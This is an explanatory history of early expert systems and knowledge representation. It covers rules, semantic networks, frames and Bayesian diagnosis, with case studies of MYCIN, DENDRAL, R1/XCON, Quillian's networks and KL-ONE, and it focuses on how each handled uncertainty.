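# Rules, semantic networks and frames in early AI, and why they handled uncertainty badly

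## Knowledge bases, inference engines and degrees of belief

An expert system is a computer program that holds the knowledge of a specialist field in explicit form and applies it to particular cases, such as a patient, an ore deposit or a faulty machine. Work on one of the first, a chemistry program called DENDRAL, began at Stanford University in 1965. Over the next twenty years, most builders wrote the knowledge down as IF/THEN statements called production rules, or simply rules; as semantic networks, in which labelled links join concepts; or as frames, which are records with named slots for the features of a typical object or situation. Much of what specialists know is only probably true, and all three notations handled this uncertainty badly, partly because of the notations themselves and partly because of the arithmetic that builders attached to them.

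### One fact in three notations

Take a small fact from the hospital laboratory. Bacteria that keep a violet dye in a standard staining test are gram-positive, and round bacteria are cocci. Gram-positive cocci that grow in chains are probably streptococci, the group responsible for strep throat and for some much worse infections. As a rule:

```
IF    the organism is gram-positive, and
      its shape is round, and
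      it grows in chains
THEN  the organism is probably a streptococcus
```

As links in a semantic network:

```
streptococcus         -- is a -->      gram-positive coccus
gram-positive coccus  -- is a -->      bacterium
gram-positive coccus  -- shape -->     round
streptococcus         -- grows in -->  chains
```

As a frame:

```
STREPTOCOCCUS
  is a:      gram-positive coccus
  shape:     round     (inherited)
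  grows in:  chains    (default)
```

"Inherited" means the program takes the value from the more general concept above. A default is a value the program assumes until someone supplies a different one.

The three versions differ slightly in content. The rule goes from what a technician sees to a conclusion, so "probably" fits naturally beside THEN. The network and the frame describe the streptococcus, so a program has to work back from the description to the organism on the slide. If a builder put a number on the "grows in" link, it would give the share of streptococci that grow in chains. The doctor wants the share of chain-forming cocci that are streptococci, which can be very different.

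According to the textbook chapter *Expert/Knowledge-based Systems*, rules suit knowledge that falls into independent pairs of condition and action, but they suit taxonomies much less well. PROSPECTOR, a program for judging mineral prospects, avoided this problem because it used small semantic networks as the conditions of its rules. One of its rules concerns the mineral barite lying over sulphides. A geologist's report of galena is relevant to that rule because the network classes galena as a lead sulphide and lead sulphides as sulphides, so nobody has to write a separate rule for galena.

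The team behind MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on antibiotics, started with a semantic network but switched to rules. They modelled the network on a program that answered questions about South American geography, and *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* mentions their "disenchantment" with the network. *The Context of the MYCIN Experiments* explains that knowledge of infectious disease was too ill-structured to draw as a network, and that the team's two medical experts found chains of rules easier to understand and criticise.

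### Keeping the knowledge apart from the program

Whatever the notation, builders came to insist on separating the knowledge base, which holds statements about the subject, from the inference engine, the general program that applies them to a case. Lucas, in *Expert Systems*, attributes this to problems with early systems, which builders wrote directly in a programming language, usually LISP. The specialist knowledge became so entangled with the procedures for using it that builders could hardly change either, even though specialist knowledge changes all the time.

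An inference engine can run in two directions. In forward chaining, it starts from the known facts, applies the rules whose conditions those facts meet, adds the conclusions to its store of facts and repeats. In backward chaining, it starts from a question. The textbook chapter *Expert/Knowledge-based Systems* has an example about car air conditioners, where the question is whether a fuse is faulty. The engine finds two rules with that conclusion, one for cars that have a part called a thermal limiter and one for cars that don't. Its store of facts doesn't establish which rule applies, so the program prompts the user, who answers that there is no limiter. The second rule also requires that the clutch has no power, which follows from another rule if a test light on the clutch wire stays off. The user connects the light, it stays off, and the engine reports a faulty fuse. The rules contain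 no instructions about when to use them, so the engine alone determines the order of the questions.

Builders hoped for three practical gains from this arrangement, and the most immediate was easy editing. MYCIN was written in LISP, which treats programs and data alike, so its rules could be stored as data that people could inspect and change. Edward Shortliffe, the medical student who wrote much of the program, quickly had a prototype that showed the physicians what followed from the rules they had stated at each meeting. Easy editing depended on modularity, which means that someone can write, add or remove a rule without regard to the others.

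Explanations took little extra work to provide. If the user of the air-conditioner program wants to know why the test light matters, the program can print the chain of rules that led to the question. This explanation is limited, because it shows how a rule is used in the computation but not why a dead clutch points to the fuse. Designers also hoped to use the same engine in a new field by replacing the knowledge base, as was later done with MYCIN's engine.

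Rule-based systems were never fully modular, even when they did not have to handle uncertainty. Rules are independent only if they communicate solely through the shared store of facts. Practical systems often tagged rules for use at only one stage of the work, and builders were sometimes tempted to let one rule leave a private message for another. Each of these shortcuts made the rules less independent and therefore harder to edit.

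### What can be uncertain

Szolovits (1995) writes in *Uncertainty and Decisions in Medical Informatics*, "Uncertainty is the central, critical fact about medical reasoning." The word has several meanings, and the streptococcus rule can be uncertain in all of them.

- The data may be wrong. A technician misreads a stain, a patient misremembers, a laboratory makes errors at some known or unknown rate.
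- The conclusion may hold only usually. MYCIN's experts used phrases such as "suggests" and "lends credence to", as its builders recall in *Uncertainty and Evidential Support*. DENDRAL's rules, by contrast, were categorical.
- The words may be vague. One of MYCIN's questions was whether an earlier dose of a drug had been "adequate", and the rules that used the answer assumed that the doctor at the keyboard and the expert who wrote the rule meant the same by it.
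- There may be exceptions that people can name. The pneumococcus is a streptococcus and usually grows in pairs. This differs from a conclusion that merely holds most of the time, because anyone who knows that the organism is a pneumococcus can set the default aside.
- Information may be missing. Laboratory cultures took one to two days in MYCIN's time, and a patient with meningitis could not wait for them.

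The rule itself may also be uncertain. An expert may be sure that a finding supports a diagnosis but unsure how strongly. MYCIN's builders conceded that the single number on each rule had to represent both the strength of the evidence and how "flaky" the rule was.

Probability theory deals directly with unreliable data, conclusions that usually hold, and findings nobody has made yet, but it is much less useful for handling vague words.

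### Bayes' theorem and a worked diagnosis

Write P(H) for the probability of a hypothesis H before a piece of evidence E comes in; this is the prior probability. The conditional probability P(H | E) is the probability of H given that E holds, and it is the posterior probability once E is known. Bayes' theorem connects it with the conditional probability that runs the other way:

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E)

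Suppose, using invented figures, that 90 per cent of streptococci and 5 per cent of other gram-positive cocci grow in chains. If streptococci make up 10 per cent of the gram-positive cocci reaching a laboratory, seeing chains raises the probability of streptococcus from 0.10 to 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045), or about 0.67. If they make up only 2 per cent, seeing chains raises it from 0.02 to about 0.27. The number a rule-writer would put beside THEN therefore depends on where the specimens come from, but the 90 per cent on the network link need not.

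The theorem has a second form that is often easier to use. The odds of H are P(H) divided by P(not H), and the likelihood ratio of E is P(E | H) divided by P(E | not H), which is how many times more probable the evidence is if H is true than if it is false. Then:

posterior odds = likelihood ratio × prior odds

In the first laboratory, the prior odds are 1 to 9 and the likelihood ratio is 0.90 / 0.05 = 18, so the posterior odds are 2 to 1, which is again a probability of two thirds.

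Real diagnoses rest on many findings, and the usual way to combine them is to assume conditional independence. Two findings are conditionally independent given a hypothesis if, once the hypothesis is known to be true, learning one finding does not change the probability of the other. A disease may cause both a fever and a rash, so among patients in general, those with one are more likely to have the other. The two are conditionally independent given the disease if, among patients who have it, those with and without a fever are equally likely to have the rash. If the findings are also conditionally independent among patients without the disease, multiplying their likelihood ratios gives the combined ratio.

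*A Mathematical Approach to Medical Diagnosis* (Warner, Toronto and colleagues, 1961) includes an example with two diseases and three symptoms. Every patient in it has exactly one of the diseases.

| | Share of patients | Symptom 1 | Symptom 2 | Symptom 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Disease A | 0.23 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| Disease B | 0.77 | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

A patient has symptoms 1 and 3 but not symptom 2. For disease A the product is 0.23 × 0.1 × (1 − 0.7) × 0.6 = 0.0041, and for disease B it is 0.77 × 0.8 × (1 − 0.2) × 0.5 = 0.2464. Dividing each by their sum gives probabilities of about 0.017 for A and 0.983 for B (the paper prints 0.984). In odds form, the prior odds of B are 3.35 to 1. Symptom 1 multiplies them by 8, the absence of symptom 2 by 2.67, and symptom 3, which is slightly more common in A, by 0.83, for final odds of about 60 to 1 in favor of B.

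Suppose symptom 1 is listed twice under different names. The calculation multiplies by 8 a second time and the odds rise to 476 to 1, though nobody has learned anything new about the patient. Warner's team knew of this danger. In heart patients, clubbing of the fingers accompanies severe cyanosis (a blue colour of the skin), so the team included clubbing in the definition of severe cyanosis instead of listing it separately.

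When there are more than two diseases, "not H" is a mixture of all the others, so P(E | not H) changes as their relative probabilities change. Treating it as a constant is an extra assumption that does not follow from conditional independence, and Szolovits remarks that a number of published papers miss this.

### How many numbers

Conditional independence can greatly reduce the number of probabilities needed to describe a problem. One yes/no hypothesis and ten yes/no findings can combine in 2¹¹ = 2,048 ways. A full description gives each combination a probability, but it needs only 2,047 numbers because the probabilities sum to 1 and the last follows from the others. If the findings are conditionally independent both when the hypothesis is true and when it is false, the description needs only 21 numbers, one for the prior probability of the hypothesis and two for the probability of each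 finding in those two cases.

Each added finding roughly doubles the first count and adds two to the second. No hospital has enough patients to estimate probabilities for thousands of separate combinations, most of which it will never see, and no expert could supply them from memory. So for most of this period, a builder who wanted to use probability had to choose between a full model that nobody could fill in and a simpler one whose independence assumptions were, strictly, false. A compromise was to allow for dependence only where it mattered, but the builder then had to find out where that was and have a way to write it down.

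### Programs that used Bayes' theorem

Several medical groups accepted the independence assumption and got good results. Warner and colleagues, at a heart laboratory in Salt Lake City, built a table of 50 symptoms against 33 diagnoses, 32 of them congenital heart diseases and one "normal". They took the entries from published studies, from the records of 1,035 patients referred to the laboratory and, for rare defects, from estimates based on how the defect affects the body. In the first 36 cases, the program's most probable diagnosis was right at least as often as the diagnoses of three experienced cardiologists.

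In one of their cases, the diagnosis depended on how the calculation handled missing symptoms. When it used only the symptoms the patient had, it gave a probability of 0.61 to tetralogy of Fallot, a combination of heart defects. When it also counted the absence of other symptoms as evidence, tetralogy fell to 0.11 and isolated pulmonary stenosis, a narrowing at the outlet to the lungs, rose to 0.83. Surgery confirmed the stenosis. The method requires an unticked box to mean that the symptom was looked for and not found.

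Warner's team also argued that testing the program tested only the table, not the equation, because the equation follows from the definition of conditional probability. This is true of Bayes' theorem, but the formula they ran also assumes that symptoms are independent and multiplies their probabilities together. When symptoms are not independent, the program would give wrong answers even if the table had the correct probability for every individual symptom.

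*Evaluation of a Computer Program for Diagnosis of Congenital Heart Disease* (Toronto, Veasy and Warner, 1963) reports a later, larger trial, in which three physicians made 202 examinations of 74 patients and the program worked from each physician's findings. The program gave the correct diagnosis a probability of at least 1 per cent in 90 per cent of the examinations, and the physicians did so in 88 per cent. The program scored higher overall only because the third physician, a resident in training, scored 76 per cent against the program's 88. The two more experienced physicians scored 95 and 96 per cent, against 89 and 93 for the program using their findings. The 1 per cent threshold is also lenient. On the stricter measure of how much probability the correct diagnosis received, the program and the physicians were nearly equal, at 62 and 61 per cent.

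In the same trial, normal hearts made up nearly 32 per cent of referrals, though the table's prior was 10 per cent. Toronto and his co-authors had warned that priors from one laboratory might not fit another, but theirs did not fit even the next series of patients in the same building. A year later, Warner, Toronto and Veasy (1964) reported in *Experience with Baye's Theorem for Computer Analysis of Congenital Heart Disease* that the program was as accurate as an experienced specialist and still improving as they refined the table.

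These programs needed the full list of symptoms at the start. *Problem-Solving Strategies in a System for Computer-Aided Diagnosis* (Gorry, 1967) described one that instead updated its probabilities after each finding and then selected the next test. Checking every possible sequence of tests would have taken far too long, so the program looked one step ahead and chose the test likely to leave the probabilities most concentrated on a few diseases. *Sequential Diagnosis by Computer* (Gorry and Barnett, 1968) compared the cost of further testing with the risk of making a diagnosis immediately.

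Their program had a store of medical information, a function that used it to interpret symptoms, and another that selected tests. A user could adapt the program to a new field by supplying new information. It separated the knowledge base from the inference engine, as MYCIN later would, but it used probabilities where MYCIN used rules, so builders did not have to give up probability to separate the two.

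In Leeds, the surgeon Tim de Dombal and his group applied Bayes' theorem to the diagnosis of sudden abdominal pain. In 1971 they tested their program alongside the surgical team on 304 emergency patients. The program gave the highest probability to the eventual diagnosis in 91.8 per cent of cases, while the most senior doctor to see each patient was right in 79.6 per cent. It classed 84 of 85 appendicitis cases correctly and mistook harmless pain for appendicitis 6 times, compared with 27 times for the senior doctors. The program's failures included eight patients whose conditions were not on its list.

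Fifteen years later Adams, Chan and colleagues (1986), in *Computer aided diagnosis of acute abdominal pain*, reported on 16,737 patients and more than 250 doctors in eight centres. The accuracy of the initial diagnosis rose from 45.6 per cent before the system was introduced to 65.3 per cent with it. This is a large gain, but a comparison of two periods can't show how much of it came from the arithmetic and how much from more careful history-taking.

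Hasman notes in a commentary on the trial that De Dombal's group had chosen their problem deliberately. Abdominal emergencies were common, seven diagnoses covered more than 95 per cent of the patients, and an operation usually showed which diagnosis was correct. MYCIN's builders knew that medical diagnosis programs traditionally used Bayes' theorem, and at first they meant the weights on their rules to be probabilities. They abandoned that interpretation partly because, for most of what their experts told them, nobody had collected the patient statistics that the theorem needs.

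## DENDRAL and R1: rules whose conclusions are certain

The rules in DENDRAL and in R1, a program that configured computers for Digital Equipment Corporation, used no probabilities, so a rule's conclusion either followed or did not. Specialists found both programs' work useful, which makes the programs a good test of the claim that builders can extend a rule-based program one rule at a time. R1 is the better test because Digital used it for years and people kept count of its rules.

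### From rewriting strings to modelling thought

The mathematician Emil Post proposed production rules in 1943, in work on what mechanical procedures can compute. His rules rewrote strings of symbols. For example, a rule that replaces "ba" with "ab" turns "bba" into "bab" and then into "abb". Repeating the rule until no "ba" remains moves every "a" in a string to the front. Post's systems are equivalent to Turing machines, the standard mathematical model of a computer, so rules can in principle express any computation.

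In the 1960s Allen Newell and Herbert Simon used rules to model human problem solving. According to *Expert/Knowledge-based Systems*, they compared the stored rules to long-term memory and the changing set of current facts to short-term memory. Newell applied the idea to an experiment in which people memorise some digits and then say whether a digit on a screen was among them. He revised his rules until a small number reproduced the results. In these models the current facts determine which rule comes next, so the programmer does not lay down a sequence of steps. Builders of expert programs kept this central feature, though they were less interested in the psychology.

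### Match, choose, act

Forward chaining in such a program is a loop. McDermott's *R1* (1980) describes the loop for OPS4, the Carnegie Mellon University rule language in which he wrote the first version of the R1 program. Working memory stores the current facts, and each cycle has three steps.

1. **Match.** The engine compares the rules' conditions with working memory and lists every rule that it can satisfy, along with the facts that satisfy it. A rule can appear more than once. If three disk drives are waiting for a place, a rule about placing disk drives matches in three ways.
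2. **Choose.** The engine picks one entry from the list. The technical name for this step is conflict resolution.
3. **Act.** The engine carries out the rule's actions, which usually add, change or delete facts in working memory.

The loop ends when no rule matches or when an action stops it.

Some engines choose the first matching rule in a fixed list, and others consider how long ago each rule last fired. OPS4 could also prefer the special case, an entry that uses all the facts another entry uses and some more, on the assumption that its author wrote it for just this situation. The choice often made no difference in R1, since any of the three disk drives would do. But McDermott relied heavily on the preference for special cases, and that preference affects modularity a good deal.

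Matching rules against working memory can be very slow. In April 1980 R1 had 772 rules with about six conditions each, and its working memory held about 500 facts on average. Comparing every condition with every fact would take about 2.4 million comparisons per cycle, and a typical order needed about a thousand cycles. Each rule's actions made fewer than three changes to working memory on average, so almost all of those comparisons would repeat those from the previous cycle.

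The Rete algorithm, which Charles Forgy developed for the OPS languages, avoids the repetition. It turns the conditions of all the rules into a network that stores which facts currently satisfy which conditions. When a fact changes, the engine passes only that change through the network and updates the matches it affects. If several rules share a condition, the network can test it once for all of them. McDermott reports that each cycle took about 150 milliseconds, essentially regardless of the number of rules and facts.

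### DENDRAL's yes-or-no chemistry

A chemist can usually find out which atoms an unknown compound contains, but it is much harder to find out how they are joined. One source of evidence is the mass spectrometer, which breaks up a sample's molecules by bombarding them with electrons and records the masses of the charged fragments as peaks of different heights.

*Applications-oriented AI Research* (Bennett, Buchanan and colleagues, 1979) describes how DENDRAL used the peaks in a spectrum. The program was built around an algorithm by Joshua Lederberg that can list every ring-free structure a given set of atoms could form. The full list is often far too long to be useful, so DENDRAL applied a first set of rules to the spectrum to draw up two shorter lists, one of fragments the molecule must contain and one of fragments it must not. The algorithm then generated only structures that had all the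 required fragments and none of the forbidden ones.

One of these rules detects ketones, compounds in which a carbon atom with an oxygen atom attached sits between two carbon chains. The carbon and oxygen together have a mass of 28. If the chains have masses *a* and *b*, the whole molecule has mass M = *a* + *b* + 28. It tends to break on one side or the other of the carbon-oxygen group, and the fragments that keep the group have masses *a* + 28 and *b* + 28, which add up to M + 28. Hence the rule:

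```
IF    two peaks have masses that add up to M + 28, and
      there is a high peak 28 units below each of them, and
      at least one of the two is itself high
THEN  the molecule contains a ketone group
```

For example, 3-octanone has a mass of 128 and chains of 29 and 71. The two peaks should appear at 57 and 99, which add up to 156, and the lower pair at 29 and 71. For one compound with eight carbon atoms and one oxygen atom, such rules cut the candidates from 790 to 3.

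Whether a particular bond breaks in a particular molecule is a matter of chance, and *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* concedes that DENDRAL's model largely ignored this. DENDRAL's builders suspected that they could ignore it because the system they were modeling was simpler than biological systems. The size of the sample probably helped too. A microgram of a compound like 3-octanone contains more than a million billion molecules, so a break that happens in one molecule out of ten still produces a dependable peak, whereas a doctor diagnosing a single patient can't average out chance in this way.

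Some uncertainty remained. Bennett and colleagues call the rules of mass spectrometry "inexact and heuristic". DENDRAL first used yes-or-no planning rules to shorten the list of candidate structures. It then used a second set of rules to predict the spectrum of each surviving structure and compared the prediction with the real spectrum. The program discarded the worst fits and ranked the rest by a score that gave some peaks more weight than others. A wrong structure that got past the planning rules could still end up at the bottom of the ranking, but if a planning rule excluded the right structure, no later step restored it.

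DENDRAL's rules also depended on one another. *The Evolution of MYCIN's Rule Form* explains that their order mattered for correct results. The builders nested the rules so that contradictory evidence never arose, and anyone adding a rule had to find the right place for it.

The program equalled human experts within a few families of compounds. It outperformed them on mixtures of oestrogenic steroids, where a chemist would have to trace every peak to every possible fragment of every ingredient. Bennett and colleagues credit systematic search for this, since the program had far less knowledge than an expert. Getting chemists to state their rules was hard work, and in 1970 the team began a second program, Meta-DENDRAL, to infer rules from known molecules and their spectra.

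### How R1 configured a computer

Digital let customers choose freely among the parts of a VAX-11/780 computer, so most of the systems it sold were unique. Someone had to check that each order was complete and work out where each component went. Digital had tried several times to automate this with conventional programs and failed. R1 took an order, typically for around 90 components, added any missing components and produced diagrams for the technicians who assembled the machine.

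R1 had a database of 420 components with about eight properties each. Of its 772 rules, 480 held knowledge about configuration, and the rest did housekeeping such as printing the output. Nearly all the configuration knowledge concerned things that engineers had already settled, such as whether a board fits a slot.

McDermott divided the work into subtasks, and each rule applied to only one of them. A rule from the subtask of assigning power supplies runs roughly like this:

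```
IF    the current subtask is assigning power supplies, and
      a module of any kind has a known position in a cabinet, and
      there is room for a power supply for that position, and
      a power supply is free
THEN  install the power supply in that space
```

Some modules, such as the unibus adaptor, need more than a power supply. This adaptor connects the computer's main internal bus to another one for peripheral devices, and it also needs a particular voltage regulator, so two further rules deal with it. Suppose that an adaptor is in place and a power supply is free, but the order includes no regulator. The general rule matches, and so does a special rule for adaptors without a regulator. The engine chooses the special rule, which adds a regulator to the order. On the next cycle that rule no longer matches, but a second special rule does, for adaptors with both parts available.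 It also takes precedence over the general rule and installs the power supply and regulator together, so the general rule never fires for this adaptor. When no other rule in the subtask matches, a rule whose only condition is the subtask itself closes it.

McDermott could order the subtasks so that each decision affected only parts of the machine that R1 had not yet configured. The program therefore rarely had to propose arrangements and then test them, although he had expected that it would. The exception was packing peripheral modules into boxes, where the program sometimes had to start again. It found an acceptable packing on the first attempt in 18 of 20 sample orders and needed three attempts in the other two.

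### Adding rules one at a time

Rules work well when their conclusions are certain, because if A implies B and A is true, then B is true whatever else anyone learns. A new rule of the same kind can add conclusions but cannot withdraw any, so its author need not reread the existing rules. Two rules that reach the same conclusion do no harm, whereas a symptom listed twice misled the Bayesian calculation. A builder can therefore split "IF A or B or C THEN D" into three rules. *Uncertainty and Evidential Support* points out that when each rule gives only partial support, all three may apply to the same case and together give D more support than the expert intended.

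R1's rules contained no degrees of belief, but they did not have this logical form either. They were instructions, and slightly more than half of the changes an average rule made to working memory altered or deleted a fact instead of adding one. Many rules also required something to be absent, such as a free power supply, so one rule could stop another from matching.

The preference for special cases also let R1 use rules that were wrong on their own. The general power-supply rule, for example, would install a unibus adaptor's power supply without the regulator. It gives correct results only because more specific rules apply first. The rule is a default with exceptions, and it came from the experts, who described their work in the form "do this, unless". They had trouble recalling the exceptions until they saw R1 make a mistake. McDermott would then copy the rule that caused the mistake and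 add a condition to the copy, so that it would override the original in the unusual case.

He found that bad side effects were rare and usually stayed within one subtask. Each subtask had about eight rules, so a maintainer had little to check. But someone had to design the subtasks to be modular, and this is a weaker property than modularity of the rules themselves.

### Accuracy and upkeep

In late 1979 six experts examined R1's output for 50 recent orders and found 12 mistakes, all easy to fix. Over the following months, experts rejected only nine of more than 300 further configurations. The program then went into wider use, and from May to December 1980 the plants filed problem reports on about 40 per cent of orders. In *The Formative Years*, McDermott divides the causes fairly evenly among wrong component data, wrong rules, missing rules, input errors and misunderstandings by the person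 reporting. If so, wrong or missing rules affected perhaps one order in six. Digital had expected at least 90 per cent of configurations to be right. The earlier tests could not have revealed all the problems, because almost a third of the rules never fired in the 20 sample orders.

R1's performance later improved. *Configuration with R1/XCon (1978)*, a set of teaching notes from Middlesex University, reports accuracy of 95 to 98 per cent and a total of 80,000 orders by 1986, with estimated savings of $25 million a year. By then the program, which Digital called XCON, was much larger. McDermott counted its rules up to 1980. Later counts come from Polit, a Digital employee, in *R1 And Beyond*; KubeDojo's online history, *The Rule-Based Fortune*; and Soloway, Bachant and Jensen (1987), in *Assessing the Maintainability of XCON-in-RIME*.

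| Date | Approximate number of rules | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April 1979 | 250 | McDermott |
| September 1979 | 750 | McDermott |
| June 1980, after a rewrite | 500 | McDermott |
| December 1980 | 850 | McDermott |
| 1982 | 2,000 | KubeDojo |
| 1983 | 2,500 | Polit |
| November 1983 | 3,300 | KubeDojo |
| 1987 | 6,200 | Soloway and colleagues |

The drop in 1980 came when McDermott and three colleagues spent about four person-months rewriting the program in OPS5, a newer version of the language. They rewrote it because piecemeal additions, each easy to make, had left the knowledge base convoluted and hard to read. Part of the reduction came from better notation and from removing tests that had proved unnecessary. But the team also eliminated about 150 rules, a fifth of the old total, by removing redundancy, finding generalisations and simplifying the configuration strategies.

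Other additions went smoothly. One assembly plant complained that R1 completed every incomplete order, when the plant wanted to build what it could and ask the customer about the rest. About 50 new rules let the program do both. Another 100 or so let it follow special instructions for particular customers. McDermott says both extensions left the existing rules almost untouched. It seems to have been easier to give R1 a new capability than to keep refining an old one.

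Maintaining R1 required a permanent staff. Digital planned a group of 12, and each person who worked on the rules took about three months to become proficient in OPS5. According to Polit, the group needed about a year and a lot of help before it could take over maintenance from Carnegie Mellon. He thought maintenance was probably the largest cost of an expert system.

Soloway and colleagues report that by 1987 about half of XCON's 6,200 rules changed every year. Changes in Digital's products must have caused much of this, since a rule about a discontinued disk drive has to be removed however modular the program is. But they also found that the program was becoming harder to change, although it still performed satisfactorily. Product changes alone would not explain that difficulty. The program's size may explain part of it, and interactions among the rules probably explain much of the rest.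 Digital responded by developing a new rule language, RIME, and writing XCON's successor in it.

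## Semantic networks from Quillian onward: inheritance and exceptions

R1's engine let a special rule override a general one, and semantic networks came to do much the same with concepts. A builder attaches a fact to "bird", every concept below "bird" inherits it, and a contrary fact attached to "penguin" overrides it for penguins. Ross Quillian built his first network in the mid-1960s to model how people remember the meanings of words, and it did not yet give inheritance any special role.

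### Comparing "cry" with "comfort"

In *Semantic Memory*, Quillian (1966) stored each meaning of a word as a small diagram called a plane. Each plane has a node for the meaning at its head and, below it, nodes for the words in its dictionary definition, with labelled links that show how those words fit together. Each of these lower nodes also points to the head of its own plane, so a program that reaches "food" in the definition of "plant" can go on to the definition of "food". A person had to code the planes by hand, using a dictionary and a good deal of common knowledge.

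To compare two words, the program searches outward from both, a method that became known as spreading activation.

1. It starts at the nodes for the two words and works on each in turn, following links one step at a time.
2. On every node it reaches, it leaves a tag with the name of the starting word and the node it has just come from.
3. If a node already has a tag from the same starting word, the program goes no further along that branch, which keeps it out of loops.
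4. If a node has a tag from the other word, the two searches have met. The program follows the tags back to both starting words and so recovers the two paths.

The searches from "cry" and "comfort", for example, met at "sad", because one meaning of "cry" is to make a sad sound and one meaning of "comfort" is to make something less sad. The search that arrived second found the tag left by the first. A further program turned the paths into rough English, producing "CRY2 IS AMONG OTHER THINGS TO MAKE A SAD SOUND" and "TO COMFORT3 CAN BE TO MAKE2 SOMETHING LESS2 SAD". The numbers identify the meanings involved, so the comparison also picked out the relevant sense of each word.

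Some paths ran through more than one definition. For "plant" and "live", the program reported that a plant gets food from the air and that food is what a being has to take in to keep living. Nobody had entered this connection as a single statement, and Quillian counted it as an inference. He calculated that if each node led to three others, more than 88,000 paths of up to ten nodes would start from a single word. The memories he built for the program were small, each containing the definitions of at most 20 words, yet the program almost always found a point where the paths from two words met.

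A meeting point shows only that two words are connected. "Plant" and "man" meet at "animal" because a man is an animal and a plant is not. Quillian coded "not", "very", "probably" and "perhaps" as tags on nodes, with up to nine grades of intensity. The search ignored these tags, so "probably" had no effect on what the program found. The program used the tags only afterwards, when it had to put a word such as "not" back into a sentence.

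Quillian tried to make the program's output more cautious by having it add "among other things" whenever it stated one fact out of several. It then produced a sentence about crying that contained the phrase four times, so he severely restricted when the program could add it.

### Canaries and reaction times

Inheritance became central in Quillian's next program, which he designed to read English text. *The Teachable Language Comprehender* (Quillian, 1969) describes a memory in which every entry began with a pointer to a more general entry, its "superset", followed by the entry's own properties. The superset of Joe Smith might be man, whose superset might be person, and then animal. The program could therefore store a property of all people once, under "person", and find it from Joe Smith by following two links.

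The psychologist Allan Collins wondered whether human memory has the same arrangement. If people store "can sing" with canaries, "can fly" with birds and "has skin" with animals, they should need longer to confirm that a canary has skin than that it can sing. In the experiment that he and Quillian published in 1969, participants read short sentences and pressed one button for true and another for false, according to the laboratory manual *Semantic Memory and Lexical Decisions*. The teaching text *What Are Semantic Networks?* gives these approximate times for true sentences:

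| Links to climb | Sentence about a property | Seconds | Sentence about a category | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A canary can sing | 1.30 | A canary is a canary | 1.00 |
| 1 | A canary can fly | 1.38 | A canary is a bird | 1.17 |
| 2 | A canary has skin | 1.47 | A canary is an animal | 1.23 |

According to the manual, each extra link adds an average of about 75 milliseconds to the response time. "A canary is a canary" is a doubtful test because a reader can confirm it by noticing the repeated word, but response times for the other true sentences rise as the model predicts. The model made no prediction about false sentences, because people can reject a sentence like "a shark plays basketball" in too many ways.

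Experiments in the early 1970s cast doubt on the network model. People confirm that a robin is a bird faster than they confirm that a penguin is a bird, although both are one link away from "bird". Eleanor Rosch found many examples of this typicality effect, as did Lance Rips, Edward Shoben and Edward Smith. Rips, Shoben and Smith also found that people were quicker to confirm that a dog is an animal than that it is a mammal. The order should be the reverse if people have to pass through "mammal" to reach "animal". Carol Conrad suggested a simpler explanation for the canary response times, which was that people associate canaries more strongly with "sing" than with "skin". When she controlled for such associations, the effect of distance largely disappeared.

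Collins and Elizabeth Loftus revised the theory in 1975, in *A Spreading-Activation Theory of Semantic Processing*, to account for these findings. In their version, links differ in strength, activation weakens as it spreads, and people may store the same property at several levels. A person judges a sentence by adding up evidence for and against it until the total passes a threshold.

This gave every link something like a number, but the number represented how easily one concept brings another to mind. The link from "robin" to "bird" is stronger than the link from "penguin" to "bird", although both animals are certainly birds. A program that used these strengths as degrees of belief would therefore treat it as uncertain that penguins are birds.

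Later evidence suggests that people can use inheritance but usually don't. In *Semantic Memory Redux*, Murphy, Hampton and Milovanovic taught people invented categories so that prior knowledge could not interfere. Response times matched Collins and Quillian's prediction in only one of four experiments, the one in which participants learned the hierarchy as pairs of category names. Still, someone who hears that a friend has bought a "muffelet", a kind of dog, will infer at once that it has four legs and probably barks.

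Inheritance saved programmers storage and typing, whether or not people relied on it in their own thinking. Jaime Carbonell adapted Quillian's networks for SCHOLAR, a program about South American geography. MYCIN's team modelled their first network on SCHOLAR, but abandoned it.

### What does a link mean?

By the mid-1970s many programs had semantic networks, and each programmer decided what the links meant. William Woods criticised this in *What's in a Link* (1975). In one of his examples, summarised by Davies (1998), a node has "telephone" as its superclass and "black" as a modifier. The node could represent a black telephone, or it could mean that all telephones are black. Nothing in the network indicates which meaning is intended, so two programs could interpret it differently.

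Woods found a similar fault in the way networks represented "every integer is greater than some integer". The usual method attached "every" to one node and "some" to another. The sentence can mean that for each integer there is a smaller one, which is true, or that a single integer is smaller than all the rest, which is false, and the network looked the same for both meanings. His remedy was to give "every" and "some" nodes of their own and put one inside the other, so that the network showed their order. Davies notes that this made the links less direct.

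This ambiguity matters for uncertain knowledge because no one can sensibly say how certain a link is until its builder chooses a meaning for it. A link from "bird" to "can fly" might mean that every bird flies, that most birds do, that a normal bird does, or that some do. One penguin refutes the first reading but not the others.

Ronald Brachman examined the most common link of all in *What IS-A Is and Isn't* (1983). He found that builders had used "is a" for about ten different relations. Some of the differences are easy to see:

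| Statement | Relation |
|---|---|
| Tweety is a canary | An individual belongs to a class |
| A canary is a bird | Everything in one class is also in another |
| A triangle is a polygon with three sides | One concept defines another |
| The eagle is an endangered species | The statement is about the class as a whole |

A program that treats all "is a" links alike makes silly mistakes. Given that Sam is an eagle and that the eagle is an endangered species, it concludes that Sam is an endangered species.

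### KL-ONE and strict definitions

Brachman had already designed a stricter kind of network, KL-ONE, which grew out of his doctoral work at Harvard in the late 1970s. KL-ONE defines a concept using more general concepts and restrictions on its "roles". A role is a relation such as "child", and a restriction limits the number of children or what kind of thing each can be.

Suppose a builder defines a parent as a person with at least one child, and a "doctors' parent" as a person with at least two children, all of them doctors. A program called the classifier compares the two definitions. Anyone with at least two children has at least one, so the classifier places "doctors' parent" under "parent", although nobody drew that link. Between concepts, "is a" now means only that whatever fits the lower definition must also fit the upper one. But Manfred Schmidt-Schauss proved in 1989 that no procedure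 can decide, for every pair of KL-ONE concepts, whether one falls under the other.

KL-ONE did not let a lower concept cancel properties it inherited. Brachman defended this rule in *"I Lied about the Trees"* (1985), arguing that if a builder can cancel any property, a node no longer defines anything. The builder could, for example, enter a rock as a kind of elephant by cancelling the trunk, the legs and the property of being alive.

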